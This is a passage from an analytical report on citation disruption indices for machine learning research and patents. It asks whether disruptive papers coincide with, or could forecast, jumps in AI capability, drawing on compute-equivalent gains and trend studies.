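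The low ranks could also mean that EDM is working as intended. These papers extended existing lines of research, and later authors stayed close to the same sources, so a measure of disruption should rank them below papers that changed the field's direction. The low ranks are a problem only if the index is meant to find important papers of every kind.

But the ranks are too unstable to support either reading. Huang's main run of EDM used 80 random walks per paper. In a first group of runs with 20 walks, the AUC for the recognised set fell to between 0.72 and 0.76. Three more runs with 20 walks, which differed from one another only in their random starting point, gave 0.59 to 0.61, about the same as D. Individual papers' ranks in the main run had a slightly negative correlation with their ranks in the first group of 20-walk runs.

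Even among the three runs that differed only in their starting point, fewer than half of the papers in one run's top tenth reappeared in another's. Huang attributes much of the instability to the order in which the program reads the walks, and warns against comparing individual ranks between differently built versions of EDM. The overall AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.83, which is too wide for a measure that is supposed to be robust. Anyone using EDM to pick out a landmark paper would at least need to average many runs.

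The study's finding about peer review is hard to interpret for the same reason. Reviewers' average scores had practically no correlation with EDM (−0.003), and accepted and rejected papers had nearly identical average EDM. Reviewers may well be poor at spotting work that will change a field's direction, or EDM may be too noisy to show that they can.

Huang also sorts submissions into types of "catalyst", including 3,063 "topic initiators", whose topics grew 7.55 times as much as those of comparison papers. However, the definition of a topic initiator already requires its topic's share of submissions to at least double. The definition also uses only a paper's topic and year, so every submission on a fast-growing topic in the same year gets the label, whether or not it started the trend. This is a reasonable way to find growing topics, but it can't identify which paper started the growth.

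Huang searched for pairs of submissions that made the same advance in the same year. Filtering left 162 candidates, only four of which were on the same topic. Huang suggests that preprints circulate so quickly that the second team to make a discovery cites the first, whereas in physics the two papers would have been independent discoveries. If so, the second paper's D may be reduced, as Higgs's was, even if the two teams worked mostly independently.

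### More papers and AI writing tools

The number of papers that could cite these landmarks has grown quickly. By Huang's count, ICLR alone received 489 submissions in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025.

Publishing more papers doesn't necessarily change D, but what the extra papers cite could. For example, a team that splits one project into several papers will probably reuse much of the same reference list. If that list includes both a model and its predecessor, the team's choice to cite them together would be counted several times in n_j.

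AI writing tools may have the opposite effect and raise scores. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* compares arXiv authors before and after they seem to have started writing with language models. The share of their references that were generalizational rose by 0.05 standard deviations relative to authors who showed no sign of using the models. D counts every such reference as disruptive for the paper that receives it, so a small rise in the scores of machine learning papers over the next few years could come from changes in how people write, with no change in how often new methods replace old ones. The estimate depends on software that guesses which texts had help from AI, though, and authors who adopt these tools may differ from others in ways that also affect what they cite.

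## Has machine learning research become more or less disruptive?

Published studies give conflicting answers. Two large studies based on citations find that AI papers became more disruptive during the 2010s, as deep learning spread through the field. A study of AI journals and a study of the text of AI papers both find a decline. The rise probably reflects a real change in how people cite AI papers, perhaps because researchers abandoned old methods faster or because scientists in other fields cited AI methods as tools. But it could also have come from references that databases failed to record.

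### The trend studies

In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) scored papers from the main AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. Average D rose sharply after 2010 for both university and company teams.

Wu and colleagues' inventory of trend studies includes a similar result. Tang and colleagues (2024) ranked 646,100 AI papers from 1950 to 2019 by disruption and found that the average percentile fell steadily until 2014 and then began to climb. The inventory also includes a contrary result from another 2024 article whose first author is named Tang. That article scored about 665,000 papers by AI researchers on their text instead of their citations, and found that the scores declined over time.

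The other two series come from student work. Van Zutphen's master's thesis, *Disruption in Marketing academia* (2023), used four AI journals as a benchmark for marketing research, and the AI papers still seemed to be getting less disruptive in the most recent years. *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research* describes Lau and Lau's final-year undergraduate project at the University of Hong Kong, which covered four leading conferences.

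| Study | Papers scored | Database | Index | Citation window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | AI conference papers, 1995–2020 | Microsoft Academic Graph | D | None stated | Sharp rise after 2010 |
| Tang and colleagues (citations) | 646,100 AI papers, 1950–2019 | Microsoft Academic Graph | Disruption percentile | None listed in the inventory | Fall until 2014, then a rise |
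| Tang and colleagues (text) | About 665,000 papers, 1961–2023 | Scopus | Text-based score | Not based on citations | Decline |
| van Zutphen (master's thesis) | Four AI journals, 1980–2019 | Web of Science | DI5 without n_k | 3, 5 and 10 years, and up to 2022 | Recent decline |
| Lau and Lau (undergraduate project) | 16,202 conference papers, 2020–2024 | OpenAlex | DI5 without n_k | None stated | Dip in 2021, rise through 2023 and 2024 |

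The flat trend in EDM that Huang found at ICLR doesn't settle the disagreement, given how unstable that index is.

### Journals and conferences

Some of the conflict could come from where AI researchers publish. Van Zutphen sampled papers from four journals: *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, *Artificial Intelligence* and *Artificial Intelligence Review*. AlexNet, ResNet, the Transformer and BERT all appeared at conferences, so his sample contains none of them. If new methods increasingly went to conferences, extensions and longer treatments of existing methods may have made up a growing share of journal papers. Average disruption could then have fallen in the journals while it rose across the field.

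Van Zutphen also dropped every paper without a DOI, the identifier that publishers register for an article. Many machine learning conference papers don't have one, so his data will be missing references to them. Missing references usually raise scores, though, so this probably doesn't explain the decline he found. Longer reference lists might explain it, because they make it easier for a later paper to share five references with the focal paper. He used regressions to adjust for changes in publication habits, but they can't make his sample representative, because it comes from four journals and the field publishes mainly at conferences.

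The Hong Kong sample has the opposite bias. Lau and Lau report that the four conferences published 5,150 papers in 2020 and more than 11,150 in 2024, which suggests a total of around 40,000 over the five years. After cleaning the data, they kept 16,202, or roughly two fifths. Of these, 59% come from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and only 12% from ICLR. The average could change just because OpenAlex became better or worse at recording one of the conferences during those years.

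### More readers outside the field

D can rise because a field gains new readers. Suppose 100 machine learning papers cite a paper introducing a new method. Of these, 20 cite none of its sources and 80 cite at least one, while another 800 papers cite only the sources. D is (20 − 80) / 900, or −0.07. Then researchers in biology, medicine and engineering write 100 more papers that cite the method paper, 90 of them without citing its sources. D becomes (110 − 90) / 1,000, or 0.02. The paper now counts as disruptive instead of consolidating, although machine learning researchers cite it as before.

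Liang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the high scores of company papers, which they think are more likely to attract citations from other fields. Their second explanation, the only one that involves displacement, is that companies often propose new network designs that make older ones obsolete. Counting citations from inside and outside machine learning separately would show which explanation matters more.

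Preprints may also have contributed to the rise. As more researchers posted them, more papers ended up with several database records, and splitting the record of an earlier paper can raise the score of a paper that builds on it. If split records became more common during the 2010s, they would have raised average scores. Merging the versions and recalculating the series would test this.

Another problem with the percentiles used by Tang and colleagues is that a surge of new, uncited papers can raise the average unless the analyst removes them. A paper that nobody has cited yet has a D of zero if other papers have cited its references. This ranks it above the median paper in science, which has a D slightly below zero.

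Even so, the rise is probably not entirely an artefact. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues' counts of vision and language methods show that researchers did replace their methods during those years. Replacement on that scale should raise D at least a little, unless later authors kept citing the old methods out of habit.

### How the choice of index can reverse a trend

The table shows two invented papers from different years. Each has 100 citations, but later authors treat their references differently.

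| | Earlier paper | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Citing papers that share no references | 30 | 20 |
| Citing papers that share one to four | 60 | 75 |
| Citing papers that share five or more | 10 | 5 |
| Papers that cite only the references (n_k) | 400 | 1,900 |
| D | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| B | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| DI5 | 0.045 | 0.008 |
| DI5 without n_k | 0.50 | 0.60 |

D and DI5 without n_k rise, while B and DI5 fall. D rises only because the larger n_k brings a negative score closer to zero. DI5 without n_k rises because it leaves out the 75 papers with a small overlap. An analyst who published only one of the four indices could report a rise or a fall from the same citations.

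Real trends may be less sensitive than this. *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* compares seven measures on physics papers from 1950 to 2010. Some agree poorly with D on individual papers, but six of the seven decline over time. However, all seven use the same citation network, so missing references could cause the same error in all of them.

CD5 scores also depend on the database used to calculate them. Pasin and Sixt compared scores from several sources and found that one version based on *Dimensions* had many more high scores than the others. Two versions for biomedical papers often had different papers in the top 1%, though they rarely placed the same paper at opposite ends of the scale.

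### Papers that are too young to compare

Lau and Lau did their project in 2025 and 2026, when papers from 2020 had about five years of citations and papers from 2024 had one or two. Without a fixed citation window, a trend across those years reflects differences in the papers' ages as well as differences between the papers themselves.

The resulting error can go in either direction. The invented sequence model looked consolidating at first and disruptive only later. If every paper had that history, the newest papers would always look the least disruptive.

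Survey articles could have the opposite effect on the Hong Kong series. Surveys often appear a few years after a method and have very long reference lists, so they easily share five references with a paper they cite. Suppose a paper gets 12 citations in its first two years. Four of the citing papers share no references with it, and two share five or more. Its DI5 without n_k is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Three years later it has 60 citations, with 14 citing papers in each of those two groups, and its score is zero. If a 2020 paper and a 2024 paper both followed this pattern, the 2024 paper would look much more disruptive because it has had less time to be cited. This could produce the recent rise, though not the dip in 2021.

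Liang and colleagues used a copy of the database from late 2021, so their newest papers had also had little time to collect citations. But Zhou and colleagues found that D more often rises than falls as papers age from five to ten years. If the same is true of younger papers, unequal citation windows would have hidden part of the increase in Liang's series instead of creating it.

Van Zutphen handled this problem best, by requiring at least three years of citations and comparing several fixed windows. By the same standard, an analyst in December 2026 could extend a three-year series to papers from 2023 and a five-year series to papers from 2021. Preprints spread machine learning ideas within months, as Huang notes, which could justify a shorter window, but the earliest citations are also the most likely to compare a new method with the one it may replace.

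### Companies and universities

Liang and colleagues found that the average D of company teams' papers was 42% higher than that of university teams' papers. When most scores are close to zero, a small gap can be a large percentage. For example, an average of 0.0142 is 42% higher than an average of 0.0100. The evidence is also a little weaker than they state. They report a t-statistic of 2.75 and a p-value below 0.001, but with a sample this large, that t-statistic gives a p-value of about 0.006.

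Company papers also receive more citations. Those from 2015 were 74% more likely than university papers to be among the most cited tenth. Since D depends partly on citation counts, this might account for some of the gap in D. The study controls for team size, seniority and subfield in regressions on citations and novelty, but not in any regression on D.

Universities did better on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by looking for unusual combinations of journals and conferences in a paper's reference list. This doesn't contradict the result for D, because novelty depends on what a paper cites, while disruption depends on what later authors cite. University researchers may combine ideas in more unusual ways while companies produce more of the methods that others adopt. In 2022, company teams introduced 25 of the state-of-the-art models in the study's data, and university teams introduced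 two.

Studies that follow individual researchers are less favorable to companies. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that AI researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. Wu and colleagues, using data on 143,000 researchers, found that it also becomes less disruptive.

Both findings could be right. Young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions are the most likely to move to industry, so companies may publish disruptive papers because they hire people who were already writing them. But the decline after a move needs to be compared with the trend among similar researchers who stayed, because researchers get older after they move and their later papers have had less time to collect citations.

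Companies also choose what to publish. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. A company might keep its most valuable method secret, or publish only results that will attract attention. Either choice would change the average D of its papers, even if its research stayed the same.

### Economics and a single algorithm

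Narrower comparisons can avoid some of these problems. Wu and co-authors compared economics papers that use machine learning with other economics papers from 2001 to 2020. The machine learning papers were more disruptive, and the gap widened after 2010. Comparing papers from the same field and year removes many differences in age and citing habits. But economists who use machine learning probably cite more computing conference papers, whose records are often incomplete, and this could raise their papers' disruption scores. The result also covers only the use of machine learning in economics, so it doesn't show whether machine learning research itself has become more disruptive.

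Papers citing the optimisation algorithm MOEA/D show a steep decline in disruption that is probably an artefact. MOEA/D handles problems with several competing goals, such as making a car both light and strong, by splitting each problem into many simpler ones and improving their solutions together. In *A Survey of Decomposition-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, Huang and Li (2024) collected 5,404 papers that cite the original MOEA/D paper and counted the citations among them. Average D fell from 0.54 in 2009 to 0.10 in 2022.

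Every paper in this collection cites the original. If the original counted as a reference, every later paper would share a reference with any focal paper, so n_i would always be zero and D could never be positive. Because the averages are positive, either the calculation left out the original or many citation links are missing.

Leaving it out would automatically produce a decline, for the same reason that truncated references in early patents do. A paper from 2009 could cite only the handful of MOEA/D papers that existed then, while by 2022 there were thousands.

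Huang and Li support their result by showing that distinct words fell as a share of all words in titles and abstracts. But that share tends to fall as the amount of text grows, because common words recur, and annual output grew from a few papers to nearly 800. Samples of equal size from each year would give a fairer comparison.

### AI patents

Few studies have measured how disruptive AI patents are. Wu and colleagues list one by Cao and Cai (2026), which covered US patents from 1976 to 2020 and found that disruptiveness declined noticeably over the last two decades in nearly every branch of AI. They also list the corrected patent series by Macher and colleagues, in which the number of highly disruptive patents recovers after 2008, especially in information technology. The two results are compatible because they cover different technologies, and because the number of highly disruptive patents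 can grow while average disruptiveness falls.

Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, calculated D for 3,237 US AI patents. They left out patents from 2020 to 2022 because these had not had enough time to collect citations. They classified the top quarter of patents by D as disruptive and the bottom quarter as consolidating. This classification is useful for comparing patents, but it can't show a trend, because a quarter of the sample will always count as disruptive.

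Patent trends also depend on whether analysts count citations to published applications as well as to granted patents. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023) criticises the original patent study for omitting citations to applications. In US patent office data, American inventors' patents look less disruptive than those of European and East Asian inventors, but *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) attributes distortions in such comparisons between countries to incomplete citation records.

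It is also hard to decide which patents are about AI. The US patent office publishes a dataset that labels them, but according to SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, the dataset identifies fewer than 40% of real AI patents, and nearly 60% of the patents it labels as AI are not about AI. If D stayed flat for the real AI patents in such a sample and fell by 0.10 for the other 60%, the average would fall by 0.06, and the analyst would wrongly report a decline for AI.

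Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a better classifier. About 97% of the patents it selects are about AI, and it finds about 91% of all AI patents. It identifies 876,668 US AI patents from 1976 to 2023, which would be a much better starting point for measuring disruption over time.

Some evidence links AI papers' disruption scores to their practical use. In *Research on the Relationship between the Disruptiveness of Scientific Papers*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 680,000 AI papers and found that patents are more likely to cite the more disruptive ones, and cite them sooner. But this may be because inventors cite widely used tools, which also tend to have high scores.

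### What a sound time series would need

A better series would use a fixed list of conferences and journals and merge the preprint, conference and journal versions of each paper. The analyst would recover missing references from the papers themselves and publish the share still missing in each year. Every paper would have the same citation window, preferably with three-year and five-year results side by side, and the series would end at the last publication year with a complete window.

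The analyst would also need to report n_i, n_j and n_k for each year, along with D, B and DI5, so that readers could see why an average moved. Reporting citations from inside and outside machine learning separately would distinguish replacement of earlier work from wider use. The analyst could remove two more sources of error by comparing papers with similar numbers of references and by repeating the calculation without shared datasets and optimisers.

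Counting the methods researchers use could provide a check on disruption indices that doesn't depend on citations. Computer vision is a good place to start because its researchers almost completely abandoned hand-designed features during the 2010s. If an index did not rise for the vision papers behind that change, there would be little reason to trust its trend for the rest of machine learning.

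## Do disruptive papers coincide with jumps in AI capability?

Disruptive papers sometimes coincide with jumps in AI capability, but capability can also jump without one. The Transformer replaced recurrent networks and greatly reduced the computing power needed to train a good language model. Other models improved mainly because developers made them larger or balanced their training differently, which gave later authors little reason to stop citing earlier methods. To find out how often the two coincide, an analyst has to measure capability without using citations.

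### How to measure a capability jump

An analyst can express a jump in capability as an amount of time by fitting a trend to earlier results and measuring how far the new result is above it. If the best score on a test has been rising by 10 points a year and a new model scores 15 points above the trend, the jump equals 18 months of progress at the earlier rate. Using time as the unit lets analysts compare tests that have different scales.

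AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, used a version of this approach that starts from the last record instead of a fitted line. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that has been improving by two units a year. The last record was 600 units, and five years later a new one reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

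The two starting points can produce different jump sizes. Suppose the previous record in the first example was set a year earlier and was already 5 points above the line. The new model then made two years of progress, 20 points, in one year, so AI Impacts would report a jump of 12 months instead of 18.

AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. Even a new result far from the trend line isn't very surprising if the line is drawn through three scattered points.

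AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, from ship sizes to explosives. Ten events produced robust jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress in at least one trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, were worth about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these results suggest an upper limit on how common jumps are. Neither of the two AI trends, in image recognition and chess, had a jump of more than ten years. But ten years is a very high threshold for AI, because a forecaster would care about even a one-year jump.

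The size of a jump can depend heavily on the trend the analyst assumes, as it does for AlexNet. Every team in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet competitions mislabelled at least a quarter of the images, and in 2012 AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, this was a jump of 3 years if the error rate falls linearly, 4 years if it falls exponentially, and 6 years if its reciprocal rises linearly. AI Impacts finds the last two more plausible, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

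The short history is a bigger problem than the choice of scale. The competition had run only twice before, so the earlier trend comes from a single year's improvement. Measured by plain error rate, AlexNet made four years of progress in one. If teams had improved half as much between 2010 and 2011, the same result would have counted as eight years of progress, a jump of 7 years instead of 3.

Recent models have been evaluated on more tests. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compares new models with the trend since early 2025. It puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

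Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was also a jump in finding them. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for securing software with the model came with up to $100 million in credits, so the increase may partly reflect a more expensive search. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. An analyst therefore needs to say which skill jumped, because a model can be far ahead of the trend in one skill and close to the trend in another.

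### How much comes from better algorithms?

Developers can improve a model by using more computing power or better algorithms. Only better algorithms are likely to appear in papers that displace earlier methods, so the share of AI progress that comes from algorithms limits how much of it a disruption index could detect.

Researchers usually describe an algorithm's contribution as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new algorithm matches an old one's results with a tenth of the computing power, it has a gain of 10.

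Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the overall rate from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They used each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In the version of their formula that fitted best,

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff is the effective size of the model and D_eff is the effective amount of training text. Both equal the real amount multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date:

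N_eff = N × e^(a × years) and D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

A model from a later year can therefore perform like a larger model trained on more text. The fitted values of a and b give the rate at which algorithms improved. Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in computing power accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance over the period, and better algorithms accounted for 5% to 40%.

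This formula can't show whether algorithms improved gradually or in jumps, because it spreads every advance evenly over the years. If one invention in 2017 had produced the entire gain, the formula would still return a smooth average rate. Ho and colleagues also tried versions that let the effect of model size and training text vary, and these fitted almost as well. The published results are too noisy to show which version is better.

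Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a small Transformer and changed one component at a time, including the optimiser and the way the model represents word order. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together with the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold. The components' gains partly overlap, so combining the gains claimed in separate papers would exaggerate total progress.

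They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Its gain over the LSTM was about 8 at one level of performance and 29 at a higher one. Extrapolating the curves gives a gain of about 77 at 2017 training budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the 3,360-fold gain. Better training data and many small improvements could explain the gap between the two estimates, or the 22,000 figure may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that the true figure could be about a tenth as large, because training budgets grew as algorithms improved and the estimate may include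 some of the benefit of larger budgets.

The Transformer's contribution is just as uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain between 3 and 46. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) estimates more than 50, based on the translation results in the original Transformer paper, and also concludes that the gain depends on scale. The estimate of 352 is the least certain, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A small error in the slope of either curve would become a large error when extrapolated to 2023 budgets. Researchers have also spent much less time learning how to scale up LSTMs, so a better training recipe might narrow the gap.

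Still, the exact size of the gain matters less here than the finding that it grows with scale, because this means one invention can keep improving efficiency for years after the paper is published. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers that use "mixture of experts", a technique in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. An analyst who looked for the paper behind the efficiency gains of 2021 might find nothing new from that year, because much of the gain came from using a 2017 design at a larger scale.

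Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is more "punctuated" than it appears from smooth trends, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. That would be encouraging for the use of disruption scores, since D should be best at finding changes of architecture. But the period they studied contains only one such change, too few to establish a pattern.

### Five advances compared

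These gains can be converted into time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training budgets for notable models have grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. Ho and colleagues' rate for algorithms is a factor of about 2.8 a year, so together they give a factor of about 11.6. An algorithm with a gain of G is then worth

ln(G) / ln(11.6) years

of progress at the average rate. A gain of 10, for example, is worth about 11 months.

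The table applies this conversion to the language-model advances and uses AI Impacts' own figure for AlexNet. Entries marked "Not checked" may or may not have a published figure.

| Advance | Citation disruption | Capability gain | Value in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Not checked | ImageNet errors fell to 16.4% | 3 to 6 years, on one test |
| Transformer (2017) | D of 0.46, probably inflated by missing references | 3 to 46 (Ho and colleagues); 77 at 2017 budgets (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 21 months |
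| Scaling from GPT-2 to GPT-3 (2019–2020) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Compute-optimal training (2022) | Not checked | 2 to 4 | 3 to 7 months |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning (2024) | Not checked | About 10 | 11 months |

These times are rough estimates. The average rate includes the gains from the Transformer and compute-optimal training, so a comparison with the rate before each advance would probably show a larger jump. But developers adopted these methods over several years, which would have spread out each gain. The AlexNet figure isn't comparable with the others because it comes from one competition and a much shorter trend.

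Among advances with a compute-equivalent gain, the Transformer has the largest gain and also a high disruption score. But one unreliable score can't establish a correlation. The other cases are more useful for working out how a paper could be disruptive without a large gain in capability, or the reverse.

GPT-3 is the simplest example. OpenAI kept nearly the same design as GPT-2 but increased the number of parameters from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. The larger model could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples, which made its paper one of the most influential in the field. GPT-3 didn't replace the Transformer or show that GPT-2's approach was wrong, so researchers had good reason to cite its paper alongside the earlier ones, which lowers its D.

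Compute-optimal training is a harder case for D, because the paper that introduced it did correct an earlier answer. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any increase in compute for larger models rather than more training text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model, Chinchilla, to demonstrate it. Later research attributed the earlier advice partly to testing on small models and leaving some parameters out of the count.

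This is displacement in the ordinary sense, since a newer answer to the same question replaced the best-known older one. But authors who explain the change usually mention both answers. Ho and colleagues cite both papers, as do Gundlach and colleagues, so both studies count towards n_j for Chinchilla. Chinchilla could therefore score as consolidating even though it changed what developers do. The capability gain was also modest, with estimates of 2 to 4 from Ho and colleagues and 3.7 at 2023 budgets from Gundlach and colleagues.

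Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model for correct answers, which encourages it to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that switching to reasoning models helped about as much as using ten times the computing power in initial training, although these models also cost more to run. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 without publishing details of its training method. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own method in a 2025 paper. Because later authors can cite that paper for a method, DeepSeek may get much of the credit in a citation index for a jump that began with an OpenAI model.

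A paper can also score as disruptive without adding much capability. Papers on optimisers are a likely example, since widely used tools tend to score high on D. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the choice of optimiser gave a gain of less than 2, which is equivalent to less than four months of progress at the average rate.

### Jumps with little to cite

Two models from 2026 were above trend, and in both cases it is hard to name a paper that an analyst could score.

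The first is Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes between an early version, taken partway through development, and the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. The early version was about as good as GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity tests, while the April version was much better and accounts for the 7-month jump. Much of the jump therefore happened between two versions of the same model, a difference that even a perfect citation database would not record.

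Outside observers agree that the model was a substantial improvement but describe the trend differently. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that the model was a step up in cyber performance, which was already improving quickly. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model didn't break the trend, after allowing for the time that had passed and for developers' renewed ability to make models larger. Instead, thezvi sees the return of growth in model size as the break.

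Whether a model counts as a jump in capability depends partly on whether the trend is measured against release date or size. A model can be 7 months ahead of the trend for its release date and exactly on the trend for its size. In that case, the cause was a larger training run. No new method needs to have displaced an old one, so there need not be a disruptive paper in the citation data.

The second model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 53 on a general index of AI capability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That was 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its Flash class. This was a big advance for Google, but it didn't raise the best score in the field, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53. A forecaster therefore has to decide beforehand whether to track one company's models or the overall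 record.

Google DeepMind's own index also put the model above trend. The company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In a heading in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research. The following month, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI systems helping researchers to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

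The two accounts may be compatible, since AI could help with many tasks without yet speeding up the whole process. Both come from the company, so neither is independent evidence. Which is closer to the truth hardly matters for citation analysis, because computing power, better organisation and help from AI systems could all produce a more capable model without a paper that displaces an earlier one.

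Companies could also have made important changes to their algorithms and kept them secret, so when a jump has no accompanying paper, outsiders often can't tell whether it came from scale alone. Secrecy is the more serious problem for anyone using past papers to estimate how often jumps occur, because if companies published fewer of their methods, the number of disruptive papers could fall while the number of capability jumps stayed the same.

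The documents that companies publish with new models mostly report test results and safety measures, and citation databases may not include them.

### How to test the link

The most direct test would compare the disruption score of each method's paper with the method's compute-equivalent gain. Benchmark scores are less suitable because each new model combines many methods with a new training budget, so its score can't be attributed to a single paper.

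The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues provide a starting list, including optimisers, normalisation, ways of representing word order and the Transformer. An analyst could find the paper that introduced each one, merge its database records, restore its missing references and calculate D, B and DI5 over the same citation window. If disruptive papers tend to bring larger improvements, the ranking by disruption should resemble the ranking by gain.

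With only eight methods, an analyst could detect only a very strong relationship, because the correlation between the two rankings would have to be at least 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 methods. Measuring that many gains would be expensive but possible for small models. However, experiments on small models might miss the most important cases, because the Transformer's advantage was much smaller at low compute budgets. The experiments would need to cover several budgets, at least for the methods whose gains seem to grow with compute.

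The analyst should choose the methods before looking at either ranking. A list of famous papers would leave out methods that replaced their predecessors without improving performance, and these are the cases most likely to count against a link between disruption and capability jumps. The analyst should also match each paper with one from the same year and subfield that has a similar number of citations, so that fame alone can't produce a positive result.

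A second test could start from the jumps in capability. The analyst would take a long-running capability index, fit the trend at each date using only earlier models, and list every model that was more than, say, six months ahead of the trend. People who know the field but haven't seen the disruption scores would then record what caused each jump and which paper, if any, introduced the method. Jumps with no paper have to stay in the results, because if half of the jumps came from larger training runs or secret methods, a disruption index would miss at least half of them, however well it scored the papers behind the rest.

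## Can a disruption index warn of a capability jump in advance?

Nobody has shown that a disruption index can warn of a capability jump in advance. CD5 is available years too late to give a warning, and a shorter citation window makes D less reliable but still too late. Measures that use the text of papers need no citations, so analysts can calculate them straight away. One of these measures moved about a year before the Transformer paper appeared, but the movement may have had little to do with Transformers.

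### What a leading indicator has to do

A useful leading indicator of capability jumps has to meet four conditions:

- Forecasters can calculate it before the jump, from data that exist at the time.
- It moves before the jump.
- It raises few false alarms.
- It improves on a forecast that extends the current trend and assumes that jumps will be as common as they were in the past.

An indicator can be available immediately and still change too late to give advance warning. For example, anyone can count the papers on a new method as soon as a conference publishes its programme, but that count may rise only after the method has become famous.

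CD5 counts citations over the five years after a paper is published, so it can't warn of a capability jump that comes sooner than that. For a forecast made in January 2018, the newest papers with a full five years of citations were from 2012. A slow index could still help if a method's advantage kept growing for years, as the Transformer's seems to have done. But by the time CD5 could be calculated for the Transformer paper, Transformers were so common that forecasters didn't need a citation index to notice them.

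A disruption index needs to be compared with a trend forecast that uses no indicator. If jumps have happened in one year out of five, a forecaster can give a 20% chance every year and be right about the overall frequency, as long as the rate continues. The index is worth having only if it raises that probability before jumps and lowers it the rest of the time.

### The "Citations Are Late" experiment

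Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tested whether the text of abstracts could reveal a change of method sooner than CD5. They studied the switch from recurrent networks to Transformers in language research, and the switch from hand-designed image features to deep networks in computer vision. For the preprints on sequence modelling, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to record the type of architecture, whether the method relied on recurrence, whether the authors disputed the need for recurrence, and whether they reported its limitations.

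These records gave four signals for each quarter. Adoption is the share of papers that rely on the established method, contestation is the share that dispute it, and stress is the share that report its limitations. Surprise measures how much the mix of architectures changed from one quarter to the next:

S(t) = Σ P_t(a) × log[P_t(a) / P_{t−1}(a)]

P_t(a) is the share of papers in quarter t that use architecture a, and the sum runs over all architectures. S is zero if the mix stays the same.

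A signal counted as an alarm if, after a baseline period, it stayed more than two standard deviations above its baseline average for two quarters in a row. The researchers wrote down the thresholds and time windows before they ran this step, so they couldn't adjust them to get an earlier alarm.

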